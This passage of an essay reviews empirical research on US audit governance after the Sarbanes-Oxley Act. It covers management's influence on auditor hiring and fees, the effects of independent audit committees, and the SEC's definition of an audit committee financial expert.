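The second percentage is rough because it is based on only 110 cases. The usual formula for a proportion gives a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the underlying rate after the rule could have been anywhere from about 38% to 57%. The rule might therefore have reduced the advantage by several points without it being detectable in so few cases. But it did not remove the advantage, since four firms with equal chances would each win a quarter of the time, well below that range.

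Firms without a tie won about 23% of the time, slightly less than the 25.0% that Dhaliwal and colleagues report. Their figure is the rate that chance would produce among four firms. The real rate must be a little lower, because every appointment that goes to a firm with a tie is one that the other firms lose. The 23% comes from applying the paper's own formula to all the appointments pooled together.

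The correction makes the tie look slightly more valuable. At 23%, a firm would have won about 25 of the 110 appointments. Firms with a tie won 52, so a tie roughly doubled a firm's chances. If each company had a tie to only one firm, the other three firms shared the remaining 58 appointments, an average of about 18% of the total each.

A tie doesn't prove that an executive pushed for his old firm. A bank may hire its CFO from whichever audit firm knows banking best, and an audit committee acting on its own might choose that firm for the same reason. In that case the rate would also stay the same after 2003, because the sensible choice wouldn't depend on who made it. The unchanged rate fits both explanations, and it supports management's influence mainly because auditors in two rounds of interviews also said that management drove the choice.

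Some evidence suggests that the audit committee has some influence. *Who Says Opposites Attract*, a paper from John Carroll University, examines who becomes the lead partner on an audit. Companies often copied their auditors on letters to the SEC, so the researchers collected partners' names from letters sent between 2004 and 2015 and looked them up on professional websites. In 1,191 cases where they could establish the partner's gender, women were 9.1% more likely to lead the audit if the company had at least one woman on its board and one among its executives, and 16.1% more likely if it had a woman on its audit committee.

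If committees merely approved whatever was put to them, their membership should not matter. But a company that appoints women to its audit committee may also favour them for other roles, whoever does the choosing, so the pattern could reflect the company's general attitudes. The pattern also concerns the choice of a partner, and a committee could have a real say in that after management had chosen the firm.

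### Whether the auditors went easier on management

Dhaliwal and colleagues also tested whether companies that hired an executive's former firm got worse audits. These companies received fewer going-concern opinions, as one would expect if the auditors were reluctant to upset the people who had brought them in. The researchers found no clear effect on two other measures, both based on the companies' earnings, and they were cautious about how much their results on audit quality could prove.

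The going-concern result deserves some weight because the opinion is the auditor's own decision, whereas earnings measures depend first on what management puts in the accounts and then on what the auditor accepts. But a drop in these opinions does not necessarily mean that auditors are issuing too few. An auditor can also be wrong by expressing doubt about a company that then survives, and a former auditor in the finance department may be good at spotting trouble early or presenting a credible rescue plan. Going-concern opinions are also uncommon, so a few cases can change the result a lot.

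The timing of the reform makes all such results harder to interpret. In a white paper described in USC Marshall's *Marshall Faculty Publications, Awards, and Honors* (2026), Lennox, one of the four authors, has since argued that regulators typically introduce major audit reforms across the entire market at once, without prior testing, and that it is surprisingly hard to say which ones work. Section 301 was introduced this way. Other parts of the Act also changed auditing around the same time, and Arthur Andersen had just collapsed. Researchers can compare the years before and after, but no large group of similar listed companies kept the old arrangement.

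An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who gets which arrangement. *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023), a working paper, reports two such experiments, one with highly experienced auditors and one with preparers, the people who draw up a company's accounts. The researcher varied who controlled hiring the auditor. Both groups saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring, as the framers of the Act would have expected. But the auditors who saw management as more powerful were more willing to challenge it, which the researcher had not expected.

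If this holds up outside the experiment, management's part in hiring may do less damage than the Act's supporters feared, possibly because auditors treat a dominant management as a warning sign and check its figures more carefully. That would also help explain why Dhaliwal and colleagues found no clear effect on earnings.

The result has two weaknesses, though. The experiment varied who hired the auditor, but it could not directly assign each auditor's view of management's power, and a sceptical auditor may be quicker both to see management as powerful and to argue with it. The participants also had no client to lose by challenging an executive.

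### Who sets the fee

Audit fees are better documented than hiring decisions because companies publish them every year. *Who's Really in Charge?* (Beck and Mauldin, 2014) used the recession of 2008 and 2009 to find out who controlled fee negotiations. Fees usually change little from year to year, which makes it hard to see whether the CFO or the audit committee prevailed, but the recession gave the two opposite incentives.

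A CFO whose company was losing money wanted a lower audit fee, which would raise profit directly and might also mean a less thorough audit that left more room to manage earnings. The audit committee had reason to accept a higher fee, because companies were more likely to fail or overstate their results and the auditor had more work to do. If fees fell a lot, the CFO had probably prevailed.

Beck and Mauldin measured power by comparing the CFO's time at the company with the committee members' average time on the board. Because a CFO works full time and a director does not, they compared quartiles rather than years. They ranked all the CFOs in the sample by tenure and divided them into four equal groups, did the same with the committees, and compared each company's two quartiles. A company might have a committee in the lowest quartile and a CFO in the highest, or the reverse.

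The sample covered 9,214 company-years, and audit fees in 2008 and 2009 were 4% lower than in the two years before, according to Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees*. Where the committee ranked two quartiles above the CFO in power, the reduction disappeared. Where the CFO ranked two quartiles above the committee, it doubled, which would make it roughly 8%. Beck and Mauldin found similar results using several other measures of power and for clients with more or less bargaining strength. The CEO's tenure did not affect the balance of power between the committee and the CFO.

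The article's headline is gloomier than these figures justify. Committees with long-serving members, working with a newer CFO, seem to have held the fee steady through a recession, which is a real influence. According to the paper's more careful abstract, the CFO or the committee mainly affects fees when the other is weak. The statute gives every committee the same authority, but committees still differ in their standing in the boardroom, and Beck and Mauldin doubted that regulation could force one pattern on the negotiations.

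Tenure is only a rough measure of power, however. An auditor might charge a company with a long-serving CFO less because it trusts the accounts more and expects less work, and a new CFO might likewise make the audit harder. Other measures of power give similar results, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out, because those measures may also reflect experience.

A 4% change in the fee is also weak evidence of a bad audit. Management may simply have negotiated a better price, and directors are supposed to look after the company's money too. Mauldin pointed to other research in which downward pressure on fees was associated with a higher likelihood of misstatements, so she thought investors should care who negotiates the fee. She did not think another law would help, because the existing mandate was already clear and old habits of influence persisted. She advised investors to check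 the company's annual filings for how long the CFO and the committee's members had served.

### Can a committee rightly take management's advice?

This influence would be harmless if management were simply giving good advice. The finance staff know whether the audit partner understands the business, answers questions promptly and brings a competent team, which directors can't easily learn for themselves. Wright gave much the same explanation for management's influence. Vandennieuwenhuysen argues that a strong working relationship can improve an audit because people communicate better. He also found some evidence, in separate archival data, that audit quality was higher when the partner's earlier experience matched the client's characteristics. The finance department is probably well placed to recognise such a match.

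This defence works only if the committee treats the recommendation as evidence and can turn it down. The procedure the European chairs described, in which the committee itself meets the bidders and draws up the final pair, would meet that condition. The tender Fiolleau and colleagues followed would not, since the committee handed over the whole decision. Wright described the committee's formal role as a rubber stamp, with management really advising whether to keep the firm. A count of how often committees reject management's preferred firm would be good evidence of which kind of process is more common, but the interviews offer only impressions.

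Management's view of auditors is also lopsided. A CFO knows whether the auditors are efficient and easy to work with, but being easy to work with could be a sign of competence or of weakness. He is best placed to tell which, but he has an interest in the answer. He knows if a partner gave way over a doubtful sale last year, and the committee can hardly rely on him to hold that against her. An executive who used to work at one of the four firms knows that firm from the inside and the others mostly by reputation, so he may sincerely recommend the firm he trusts without being able to say that it is the best of the four.

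It is less clear that committees would choose better by themselves, though their aims seem right. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which committee members made a series of choices between auditors, each involving a trade-off. This method shows what people value more reliably than asking them directly. The members cared most about accuracy, meaning whether the audit gets the accounts right, and almost as much about how well the auditor communicated. They gave less weight to experience, quality controls and the auditor's record in regulatory inspections. Interviews with committee members supported these findings.

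In a real tender, however, the members can't see accuracy. Participants in the Dutch tenders thought the quality differences between bidders were negligible, so they relied on other signals, above all a good relationship. An inspection record is one of the few signs of quality that come from neither the bidder nor the CFO, so it is a little unfortunate that members in the choice study ranked it below communication. Other signals may be worse. Texas McCombs' *Auditing Committees Hire Handsome Partners* describes research by Hallman and Kachelmeier in which committees without Big Four experience were more likely to pick an audit partner for good looks, and such committees might do better to listen to their CFO.

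If the large firms really differ so little in quality, management's recommendation probably does shareholders little harm when the auditor is chosen. The risk comes later, if the audit partner believes that the CFO who helped her win the account could also make her lose it. The going-concern result suggests that this belief may affect audits, while the experiment points the other way. The bidders in the tender that Fiolleau and colleagues followed evidently believed something similar, since they spent their time trying to impress management.

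## Do independent audit committees lead to better audits?

An auditor who expects to lose a client for reporting bad news needs someone at the company who will protect her from dismissal. Section 301 gave that job to directors who take no money from the company beyond their directors' pay, on the theory that they owe the chief executive less. If the theory is right, companies whose audit committees are more independent should receive more unwelcome audit opinions, dismiss fewer auditors for giving them and publish more reliable accounts.

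Audit committees varied widely in independence before 2003, so researchers could compare them. Most early studies of audit opinions and auditor dismissals found what the theory predicts. Studies of companies' accounts had conflicting results, and the most direct test of companies that the rules forced to change found no gain.

### Bad news and the threat of dismissal

The accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal (2000) studied 217 manufacturers in serious financial distress in 1994. The larger the share of company insiders and "gray" directors on a manufacturer's audit committee, the less likely it was to receive a going-concern opinion, according to the summary in Klein (2000), *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*. Gray directors are not employees but have some other tie to the company, such as a past job there, a relative in charge or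 a business contract.

Carcello and Neal were right to look only at distressed companies, because a healthy company should not get a going-concern opinion whoever sits on its audit committee. But their result may have another explanation. A company with relatives and business partners on its board may also have people who will lend it money in a crisis, in which case an auditor who expressed no doubt about its survival may have been correct.

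In *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports* (2003), the same two researchers studied whether companies dismissed their auditors after receiving new going-concern opinions from the six largest audit firms of the time between 1988 and 1999. Companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor when the audit committee had more independent members, more experience of corporate governance and smaller shareholdings in the company. The link between committee independence and keeping the auditor grew stronger over the period.

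Carcello and Neal also found that independent committee members left at a significantly higher rate after an auditor's dismissal. Some may have resigned in protest, and management may have pressured others to leave. In either case, management probably initiated the dismissal over the independent directors' objections. A few may have wanted to leave the board because the company was failing.

Dismissal matters because it is management's main threat against an auditor, and Section 301 gives that decision to the audit committee. An auditor who expects the committee to refuse a CFO's request for a new firm has less reason to give in to management.

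Some companies did replace their auditor to get a more favourable opinion, a practice called opinion shopping. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, looked for it among auditor dismissals at US companies between 1996 and 1998. Companies tended to dismiss their auditor when it was more likely than a newly appointed firm to give an unfavourable opinion. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of dismissals. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than the others, which is consistent with management waiting until it could guess the auditor's conclusion.

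The other 83% of dismissals happened for different reasons, so most would still have happened if committees had vetoed every attempt at opinion shopping. But the 17% probably understates how often management applied pressure, because an auditor who gives in keeps the client and isn't counted.

Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *The role of audit committees in managing relationships with external auditors*, studied fees and dismissals after the Act took effect, using 2,393 observations. They found that stronger committees demanded more assurance from the auditor and were less likely to dismiss it. They also found fewer dismissals after unfavourable opinions and less involvement by the full board, which they read as signs that auditors had become more independent. They concluded that differences between committees still mattered even though the Act had forced all of them to improve.

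Of the two findings on dismissals, the one on unfavourable opinions is more useful because it concerns the situation in which an auditor needs protection. A low overall dismissal rate could mean that the committee stands by its auditor or that everyone has become too comfortable, as at Enron, where the committee never tried to replace Andersen.

Other researchers found that the pattern in the studies of the 1990s had faded. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, which also uses data from after the Act, found no significant link between the members' accounting expertise, or the committee's other characteristics, and whether a company received a going-concern opinion. Accounting expertise also did not predict whether the company then dismissed its auditor.

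The small differences that remain between committees shouldn't predict anything if the Act worked and every committee now protects its auditor, or if the make-up of the committee never mattered much. A researcher with data only from after the Act would have trouble telling which explanation is right.

There is also some disagreement about whether the legal tests pick out the right people. Cardwell, Sennetti and Poulson (2011), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Need for Audit Committee Independence*, distinguished apparent independence (outside membership as the Act defines it) from effective independence, such as a committee's support for an auditor who issues a going-concern opinion. They present evidence from the textile industry against the assumption that the first leads to the second. Evidence from one industry can't overturn the wider pattern, but it can show that a director who fails the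 legal test may still back the auditor.

### Whether the accounts improved

Protecting the auditor is only worthwhile if the published accounts get better. The best-known study of this is by April Klein of New York University, whose October 2000 draft gives its methods and figures in detail. She collected 687 observations of large, non-financial US companies in the S&P 500 share index from 1992 and 1993. Independent directors made up the entire audit committee in 43.4% of cases and at least a majority in 86.7%.

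Klein measured abnormal accruals. Every company's profit differs from the cash it took in, because customers pay late and machines wear out over years. For each industry, she estimated the normal gap from a company's sales growth and the value of its property and equipment, and she treated the rest as abnormal. She counted positive and negative amounts alike, because executives sometimes want to lower profit too, for instance before they buy the company themselves. The median company's abnormal accruals were about 4% of its assets.

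Klein found that companies whose audit committees had an independent majority had abnormal accruals about a third smaller than other companies' (a coefficient of −0.39 on a logarithmic scale), after allowing for company size, debt, recent losses and several other factors. To her surprise, she found no such relation for full independence, which the stock exchanges had just made compulsory. That coefficient was 0.04, slightly in the wrong direction and easily explained by chance, though her margin of error leaves room for a reduction of perhaps a fifth.

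The result for committees with an independent majority is also less solid than it looks. When Klein raised the cut-off to 60% in a simpler comparison, the relation was no longer statistically significant. Any majority on a committee of three, four or five people is already at least 60%, so the change should have reclassified few companies. Only about 90 of the 687 observations lacked an independent majority, and the finding may depend on a few of them.

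Klein (2002), the version published in a journal two years later under the same title, is more favorable to independence. It reports that abnormal accruals were generally lower where the audit committee was more independent, and that they rose sharply at companies that made the committee less independent. The largest effects still appeared where independent directors were a minority. The finding about companies that reduced independence is valuable because it follows the same companies over time, but a company that drops independent directors may be changing in other ways too.

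Klein's draft also found much smaller abnormal accruals at companies where an outside shareholder with at least 5% of the company sat on the audit committee. This seems to conflict with Carcello and Neal's finding that committees with smaller shareholdings protected auditors better. Both findings could be true, because an investor with a large long-term stake wants to know what the company is really worth, while a director with a few thousand shares may mostly fear that a going-concern opinion will lower the share price. But only about a dozen of Klein's companies, fewer than 2%, had such an investor on the committee, so the apparent conflict may be due to chance.

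Restatements are more concrete evidence than accruals because the company itself admits the error. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004) found that companies with fully independent committees were less likely to restate their accounts, while having at least three members made no difference. This summary of their result comes from the review of earlier research in Kim and Klein (2017), *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee Composition Benefit Investors?*

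The rest of that research is mixed. Kim and Klein list five papers that link fully independent committees to less fraud, fewer restatements or less aggressive earnings management, and three that find no link. One paper is on both lists. For the percentage of independent members, five papers find a benefit and four do not. Counting papers is a crude method, because a study of a rare event such as fraud can easily miss a real effect, and journals may be more likely to publish positive results than null ones. Still, if full independence had a large and general effect on the accounts, the results would probably be less evenly split.

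### Do good committees make good companies, or the reverse?

All these comparisons share a weakness, because companies chose their own committees. Suppose a careful chief executive hires a strict head of accounting and also recruits independent directors. A researcher will find both clean accounts and an independent committee at her company, even if the committee does nothing. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data show a pattern but cannot identify its cause.

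The bias can also make a useful committee look ineffective. A company that has just had an accounting scandal may recruit independent directors to reassure investors, and its accounts may stay messy for a while. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size and debt, but not for unmeasured ones, such as an executive's honesty.

To avoid this problem, researchers can study companies that were forced to change their audit committees. Kim and Klein used the stock exchange rules of December 1999, which required audit committees to have at least three members, all independent. Before Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, started the process that led to the rules with a speech in September 1998, only 40.8% of the 1,122 companies in their sample met that standard. The rest had to change their committees.

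The 1999 rules are a clearer test than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because they dealt with little besides audit committees, met little opposition and came before Enron. The Act changed many things at once while Congress argued over its contents. Two teams that studied how share prices reacted to the Act chose mostly different dates and reached opposite conclusions on whether investors expected it to curb earnings management.

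Kim and Klein test two theories. If executives had kept audit committees weak to protect themselves, forcing companies to change their committees should make the companies more valuable, and share prices should rise as investors learned that the rule was coming. If companies had already picked the committees that suited them, balancing independence against knowledge of the business and time to do the work, forcing a change should either leave their value the same or reduce it.

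They examined share prices on eight dates, from Levitt's speech to the SEC's approval of the rules on December 14, 1999, and removed the part of each movement that general market trends would explain. The average abnormal return, calculated from the eight figures in the paper's table, was about 0.05% per date, which is indistinguishable from zero. (The paper's text gives 0.48%, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.) The only statistically significant rise came when the members of the Blue Ribbon Committee were announced. With eight dates, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will pass the usual significance test by luck.

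Companies that would have to change did no better than companies that already complied. Investors also did not favour the ones with the most to gain, meaning those with recent restatements or high abnormal accruals. However, judging by the reported margins of error, the test would probably not have detected a total gain of around 1% of a company's value spread over the eight dates.

Investors might have ignored the rules because they expected lax enforcement. Kim and Klein therefore repeated the test using dates between January and August 2002 linked to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made the same standard federal law. Companies that did not meet the standard did slightly worse than the others on one team's dates and no differently on the other team's. Kim and Klein found no sign in either case that investors welcomed the change.

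### What happened to the accounts of companies forced to change

Investors could have been wrong, so Kim and Klein also looked at the accounts. They followed 920 companies, of which 536 fell short of the standard in September 1998 and 384 already met it. They compared the year before Levitt's speech with the year from mid-2001 to mid-2002. If independence improves accounts, the 536 companies' accounts should have improved relative to the others, because only those companies had to change their committees.

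Restatements became more common in both groups. Kim and Klein found no significant difference between the groups in the change in restatements, fraud-related restatements or abnormal accruals. Their method assumes that the groups would have followed similar trends without the rules. Kim and Klein tested this assumption on the years before the rules, and it mostly held, except for accruals at companies with too few committee members and, more weakly, restatements at companies whose committees weren't fully independent.

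I put less weight on this result than on the share prices, and Kim and Klein do too. The SEC introduced another disclosure rule during the transition, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals broke in the year they used for the comparison. Their figures for the late 1990s also suggest that only 1% to 2% of companies a year had a restatement due to fraud, or about five to ten of the 536. If the new rules had prevented a third of those cases, the difference would be two or three companies, too few for any statistical test to detect reliably.

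Many of the 536 companies also may not have changed much. The share of companies that fell short of the standard was 59.2% in 1998 and still 32.7% in 2002, just before the Act. Some of these companies probably complied with the exchanges' rules but failed the stricter definition in Kim and Klein's database, which didn't count anyone who had ever worked for the company as independent. About 2% openly used an exception in the rules, including Apple and Costco, which said they needed a particular director's experience. Including companies that didn't really change makes the effect of the rules look smaller than it is.

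Klein found a benefit from having an independent majority, and Carcello and Neal warned about committees dominated by affiliated directors. But by the early 1990s almost nine in ten of the large companies in Klein's sample already had an independent majority. The rules of 1999 and 2002 mostly moved companies from a majority to full independence, a step for which Klein's draft had found no effect. The findings may therefore be consistent: independence may well matter a great deal, while the rules requiring full independence may have achieved little. No one has tested this interpretation, and the evidence for the majority threshold is thin.

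Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) and Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) also used the 1999 rules, but to study whether independent directors on the whole board make a difference. Companies that had to change their audit committees to comply often needed more independent directors, so the rules raised the independence of some boards and not others, for reasons the companies had not chosen. Researchers can therefore isolate the part of the change in board independence that the rules caused. According to Kim and Klein, this work relates changes in board independence to companies' performance, earnings management or openness with investors. Armstrong, Core and Guay found a link between board independence and financial transparency.

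This method is more useful for studying boards than audits. It assumes that the rules affected a company only by making its board more independent. But they also changed the audit committee directly, as intended, so a gain in transparency could have come from the committee, the rest of the board or both.

### Was there ever enough evidence for the mandate?

The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that the Act's governance provisions were window-dressing. For audit committees, this would mean that companies reshuffled their existing directors to meet the rule on paper and otherwise carried on as before. Kim and Klein could not test this directly, but they present some evidence that this was not the main way companies complied. However, they found no benefit even though committees had become more independent, which supports the critics on a different point.

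It is fair to criticize Congress for requiring full independence without good evidence for it. The 1999 rules were less than three years old, and nobody had yet measured their effects. Klein's draft, available since 2000, had found no benefit from full independence. Researchers had not settled whether having an audit committee at all reduced fraud. Klein mentions two 1996 studies that reached different answers, one using 96 companies the SEC had accused of wrongdoing and the other using 75.

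The evidence for requiring independent audit committees looked stronger in 2002 than it did later. Nearly all the papers on Kim and Klein's lists that found no benefit from independence came out after the Act passed. The earlier papers mostly found that independence was associated with less fraud or more candid auditors. A legislator who read them that summer, just after WorldCom went bankrupt, could reasonably have thought that the research supported the mandate, even though few of the papers had dealt with the identification problem.

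Supporters of the mandate can also say that averages are the wrong test. The rule is meant to stop the rare company whose executives would pack the committee with friends, and preventing a few disasters might justify it even if the typical company gained nothing. This defence is very hard to check. At Enron, committee members without financial ties behaved no differently from those with them, and investigators blamed the failure of WorldCom's committee on too little time and understanding.

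A better reply is that none of these tests covers everything in Section 301. Kim and Klein measured the effect of changing who sits on the committee. The Act also made the committee directly responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, at nearly every listed company at about the same time. Hoitash and Hoitash's results on this change are encouraging, but executives' former audit firms were as successful at winning appointments as before. If management still chooses the auditor in practice, the independence of committee members can have only a limited effect.

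### Why the question has become harder to study

Apart from exempt companies, every listed company must now have a fully independent audit committee, so researchers have almost no companies without one to use for comparison. In 1998 a researcher could compare hundreds of companies that met this standard with hundreds that did not. Today the companies that don't meet it are mainly those that have just gone public and are still in their one-year grace period, along with some foreign issuers. Newly listed companies differ from older ones in so many ways that it would be hard to isolate the committee's effect.

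Researchers have therefore moved on to comparing independent directors with one another on traits such as financial training, legal knowledge or friendship with the chief executive. Kim and Klein point out that the conclusions of this newer work apply only to independent directors. The newer work can't show whether independence itself was worth requiring.

Kim and Klein suggest that the SEC could ask Congress to replace the mandate with disclosure, so that companies could choose the make-up of their audit committees but would have to publish it. Section 407 already works like this for financial experts. Given their results, the cost to the average shareholder would probably be small, though the companies most likely to use the freedom are the ones whose executives most want a friendly committee. The change would also let researchers compare companies with different kinds of committee again.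 But because companies would be choosing their own committees, it would be no easier than it was in the 1990s to separate the effect of a good committee from the effect of a well-run company.

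## Does a financial expert on the committee make a difference?

An independent director who doesn't understand the accounts has to take someone else's word for them, usually the CFO's. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is meant to address this. It requires a company to disclose each year whether its audit committee includes at least one financial expert and, if it doesn't, to explain why. It does not require the company to have one.

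Congress left it to the SEC to define "financial expert." The SEC's package of proposals drew over 200 letters, and the definition attracted more comment than any other part. That is understandable, because the definition would determine which companies had to disclose that they had no such expert on their audit committee.

### Who counts as an expert

The SEC (2003) listed five attributes that an "audit committee financial expert" must have in Release 33-8177, which adopted the rule. She must understand accounting principles and financial statements. She must be able to judge how a company applies those principles to estimates, accruals and reserves, where executives tend to have the most room for choice. She must have prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated financial statements roughly as complex as the company's, or actively supervised people who did. She must also understand internal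 controls (the company's own checks on its bookkeeping) and what an audit committee does.

Under the rule, a director can acquire these attributes by working as a CFO, controller, accountant or auditor, by actively supervising someone in such a role, or by overseeing or assessing how companies or audit firms handle financial statements, as a banking regulator might. The rule also accepts "other relevant experience", but a company that relies on this must briefly list that experience. Neither a degree nor previous service on an audit committee is enough on its own.

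One person must have all five attributes. Some commenters wanted the SEC to let committee members qualify collectively, but the Act refers to "at least one member" and the SEC took that literally.

The full board must decide whether anyone on the committee qualifies as a financial expert. It can't decline to decide, or list every member's qualifications and leave readers to judge. If someone qualifies, the company must name the expert in its annual report and say whether he or she is independent of management. The independence disclosure matters mainly for companies that report to the SEC but aren't listed on an exchange, because Section 301 does not cover their committees. The board can stop looking once it has found one expert. The SEC's October 2002 proposal would have required companies to disclose how many experts they had and name them all.

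Many commenters feared that shareholders would sue the named director first. The SEC still required companies to name the expert, but it added a safe harbor, a provision that protects people from liability. Under it, being named doesn't increase the director's duties or liability or reduce those of the other members. It also doesn't make the director an "expert" under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over misleading documents in a share sale and has different rules for professionals who vouch for parts of those documents. The SEC said it believed state law should treat the director the same way.

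### How supervisors got in

The proposed definition stayed close to the wording of the Act. An expert would normally have been an accountant, auditor, CFO or controller at a company that reported to the SEC. The expert would also have needed direct experience of preparing or auditing comparable financial statements, and of applying accounting rules to comparable estimates. A board could have accepted equivalent experience from another kind of job if it disclosed its reasons.

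The law firm Wachtell Lipton, in *Audit Committee/Financial Expert* (2002), complained within a week or so that the SEC had followed the Act too closely. Most commenters on the definition also found it too narrow. Small companies expected trouble finding anyone who qualified. Some companies said their committees were exemplary even though no member would qualify. Others pointed out that in insurance or oil, nearly everyone with experience of the reserves particular to the industry had ties to a competitor. Some also objected on principle that an audit committee oversees the accounting rather than doing it, and can hire an accountant when it needs one. Investors, however, generally supported the SEC's approach, and some wanted companies to disclose more.

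The SEC gave way on most of the details of its definition. It accepted people who analyse or evaluate financial statements for a living, such as investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts, on the reasonable ground that these jobs teach people to be sceptical of the figures. It also accepted people who had supervised accountants. It dropped the requirement that the experience come from a company reporting to the SEC, and made clear that it need not come from the same industry.

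The SEC counts supervising as experience only if the supervisor took part in resolving the same kinds of accounting questions as the people below her and has general expertise at least comparable to theirs. It said that nobody should presume a chief executive qualifies, and that one who mostly ran operations probably wouldn't. A chief executive who spent weeks with her controller working out how much to write off a failed factory might qualify, while one who signed whatever the CFO brought him should not. But the board decides who qualifies, and courts seldom overturn a decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information.

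Perkins Coie's *Financial Experts and Codes of Ethics* (2003) called the final definition "more realistic". The SEC reopened the question in 2015, when it asked whether to change the qualifications for audit committee members. Dennis Beresford, a former head of the body that writes US accounting standards and one of the three directors who had investigated WorldCom, replied that the wording on supervision had let too many people qualify without the necessary knowledge of accounting and auditing. *Audit Committee Expertise* (Szerwo, 2017), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, reports that others who wrote to the SEC agreed with him.

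### New accountants or new labels?

The share of S&P 500 boards that identified at least one financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% in 2004. Over the same period, the number of named experts rose from 146 to 832, according to figures from the search firm Spencer Stuart in Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005).

Most of that jump was probably relabelling. Companies had to disclose whether they had an expert only for fiscal years ending on or after July 15, 2003, so a director who had served on the committee for years could first be labelled an expert then. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, reviewed committee members' biographies using the SEC's broad definition. They found that 48.7% of members already had financial expertise in 2001, before the Act, or nearly two people on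 the average committee. By 2008 the share was 59.5%, or 2.2 people. Some committees presumably had no expert in 2001 and needed to recruit one, but the typical company only had to name an existing member.

Companies also recruited some experts from outside their boards, including nearly half of the experts who joined an audit committee in 2004. About 40% of new committee chairmen that year had a CFO or accounting background, up from 10% the year before.

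Committees were slower to add accounting experts, whom Szerwo defined as members who were certified public accountants or had worked as an auditor, CFO, chief accounting officer or controller. Their share of the average audit committee rose from 19.5% in 2002 to 36.7% in 2014, or from fewer than one member to about one and a half on a committee of four. The share of committees with a former audit partner rose from 12.9% to 28.0% over the same period.

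The SEC's definition did not require any of this, since a company could often have named a retired chief executive instead. Boards may have wanted accountants for the extra work that other parts of the Act created, or they may have found an accountant the easiest expert to defend. Section 407 only required disclosure, but it seems to have changed who sat on the committees over about a decade. Other reforms of the period encouraged the same change, so Section 407 was not the only cause.

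### What investors thought an accountant was worth

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, measured abnormal share returns over the three days around the announcement of each of 702 new outside directors whom companies assigned to audit committees before the Act took effect. They compared directors with accounting expertise to directors who would qualify as financial experts only under the SEC's wider definition. Share prices rose when companies appointed directors with accounting expertise, but did not react to the other financial experts.

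This is decent evidence against the wider definition, partly because companies at the time were not yet appointing accountants to satisfy a federal rule. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* is consistent with this. Across 136 voluntary announcements between 1990 and 2001, mostly by small Nasdaq companies, share prices rose when the new member had financial expertise.

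But a price reaction measures what investors expect. They might expect the accountant to improve the audits, or they might take her appointment as a sign that management has nothing to hide, which would be good news even if she had no effect on the audits. DeFond and colleagues found the rise mainly at companies that already had relatively strong governance. This fits the first explanation a little better, since an accountant can presumably do more on a board that listens to her. Szerwo also cites a 2013 paper by Singhvi, Rama and Barua, which found that share prices fell when accounting experts left audit committees but not when other directors did. Investors may have valued the accountants, or they may have worried that the accountants left because they had seen problems.

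### What the accounts show

Krishnan and Visvanathan (2008), in *Does the SOX definition of an accounting expert matter?*, studied accounting conservatism at S&P 500 companies. Conservative accounts record likely losses promptly but wait for firm evidence before recording gains, so they are harder to use to make a company look better than it is. Companies whose audit committees had more financial expertise tended to have more conservative accounts, but only when the researchers counted accountants alone as experts. Even then, this link did not appear at companies with weak boards.

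Conservatism is one sign of good accounts, and other signs give a more mixed picture of which experts help. *The association between accruals quality and the characteristics of accounting experts* (Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi, 2010) used data from after the Act to study how different experts work together. It looked at accruals quality, roughly how closely the profits a company books in advance match the cash that later arrives. Finance experts complemented the accountants, apparently because they knew the business and its industry. Supervisory experts, whom the SEC's final rule had let in, added nothing to either group.

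These studies are fairly small (Badolato and colleagues put them at 929 and 770 observations). They also mostly compare one company with another, so they have the same problem as the research on independence: well-run companies may choose better committees. *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality* gets round this by following the same companies before and after 1,590 audit committee appointments made between 2003 and 2005. It found no detectable change in reporting quality, on average, after an accounting expert joined, though companies with strong governance improved more than companies with weak governance.

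Szerwo's sample is much larger, with 24,163 company-years from 2006 to 2014, from companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares. He measured accruals quality, restatements serious enough that the company told investors to stop relying on the old figures, and material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's internal controls. Companies whose committees had a larger share of financial experts had better accruals quality and fewer material weaknesses, but no fewer restatements. Accounting experts did no better than other financial experts on any of these measures, and neither did former audit partners, who should know more about auditing than anyone else on a board.

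So the gap that earlier researchers had found between accountants and other experts was gone. Szerwo then split the experts by when they had first joined the audit committee of any US public company. Former audit partners who had done so by 2001 were the only group associated with better results on all three measures. Adding one of them to a committee of four was associated with a fall in the predicted chance of a serious restatement from 2.1% to 1.2%, and of a material weakness from 2.4% to 1.4%. Former partners who first joined later made no detectable difference.

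Szerwo concludes that Section 407 changed the relationship, because companies that chose an accountant voluntarily benefited more than companies under regulatory pressure. That is plausible, but experience could explain the same pattern. Anyone who first joined an audit committee by 2001 and was still serving on one between 2006 and 2014 had years of practice, and boards had kept or rehired them throughout. Szerwo found the same result at companies that appointed these veterans after the Act, which suggests that the veterans themselves were better, regardless of why companies chose them. The findings also call for some caution because two of the three results are only just significant, and pass the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that experts can't make things worse. He made 18 such comparisons in all.

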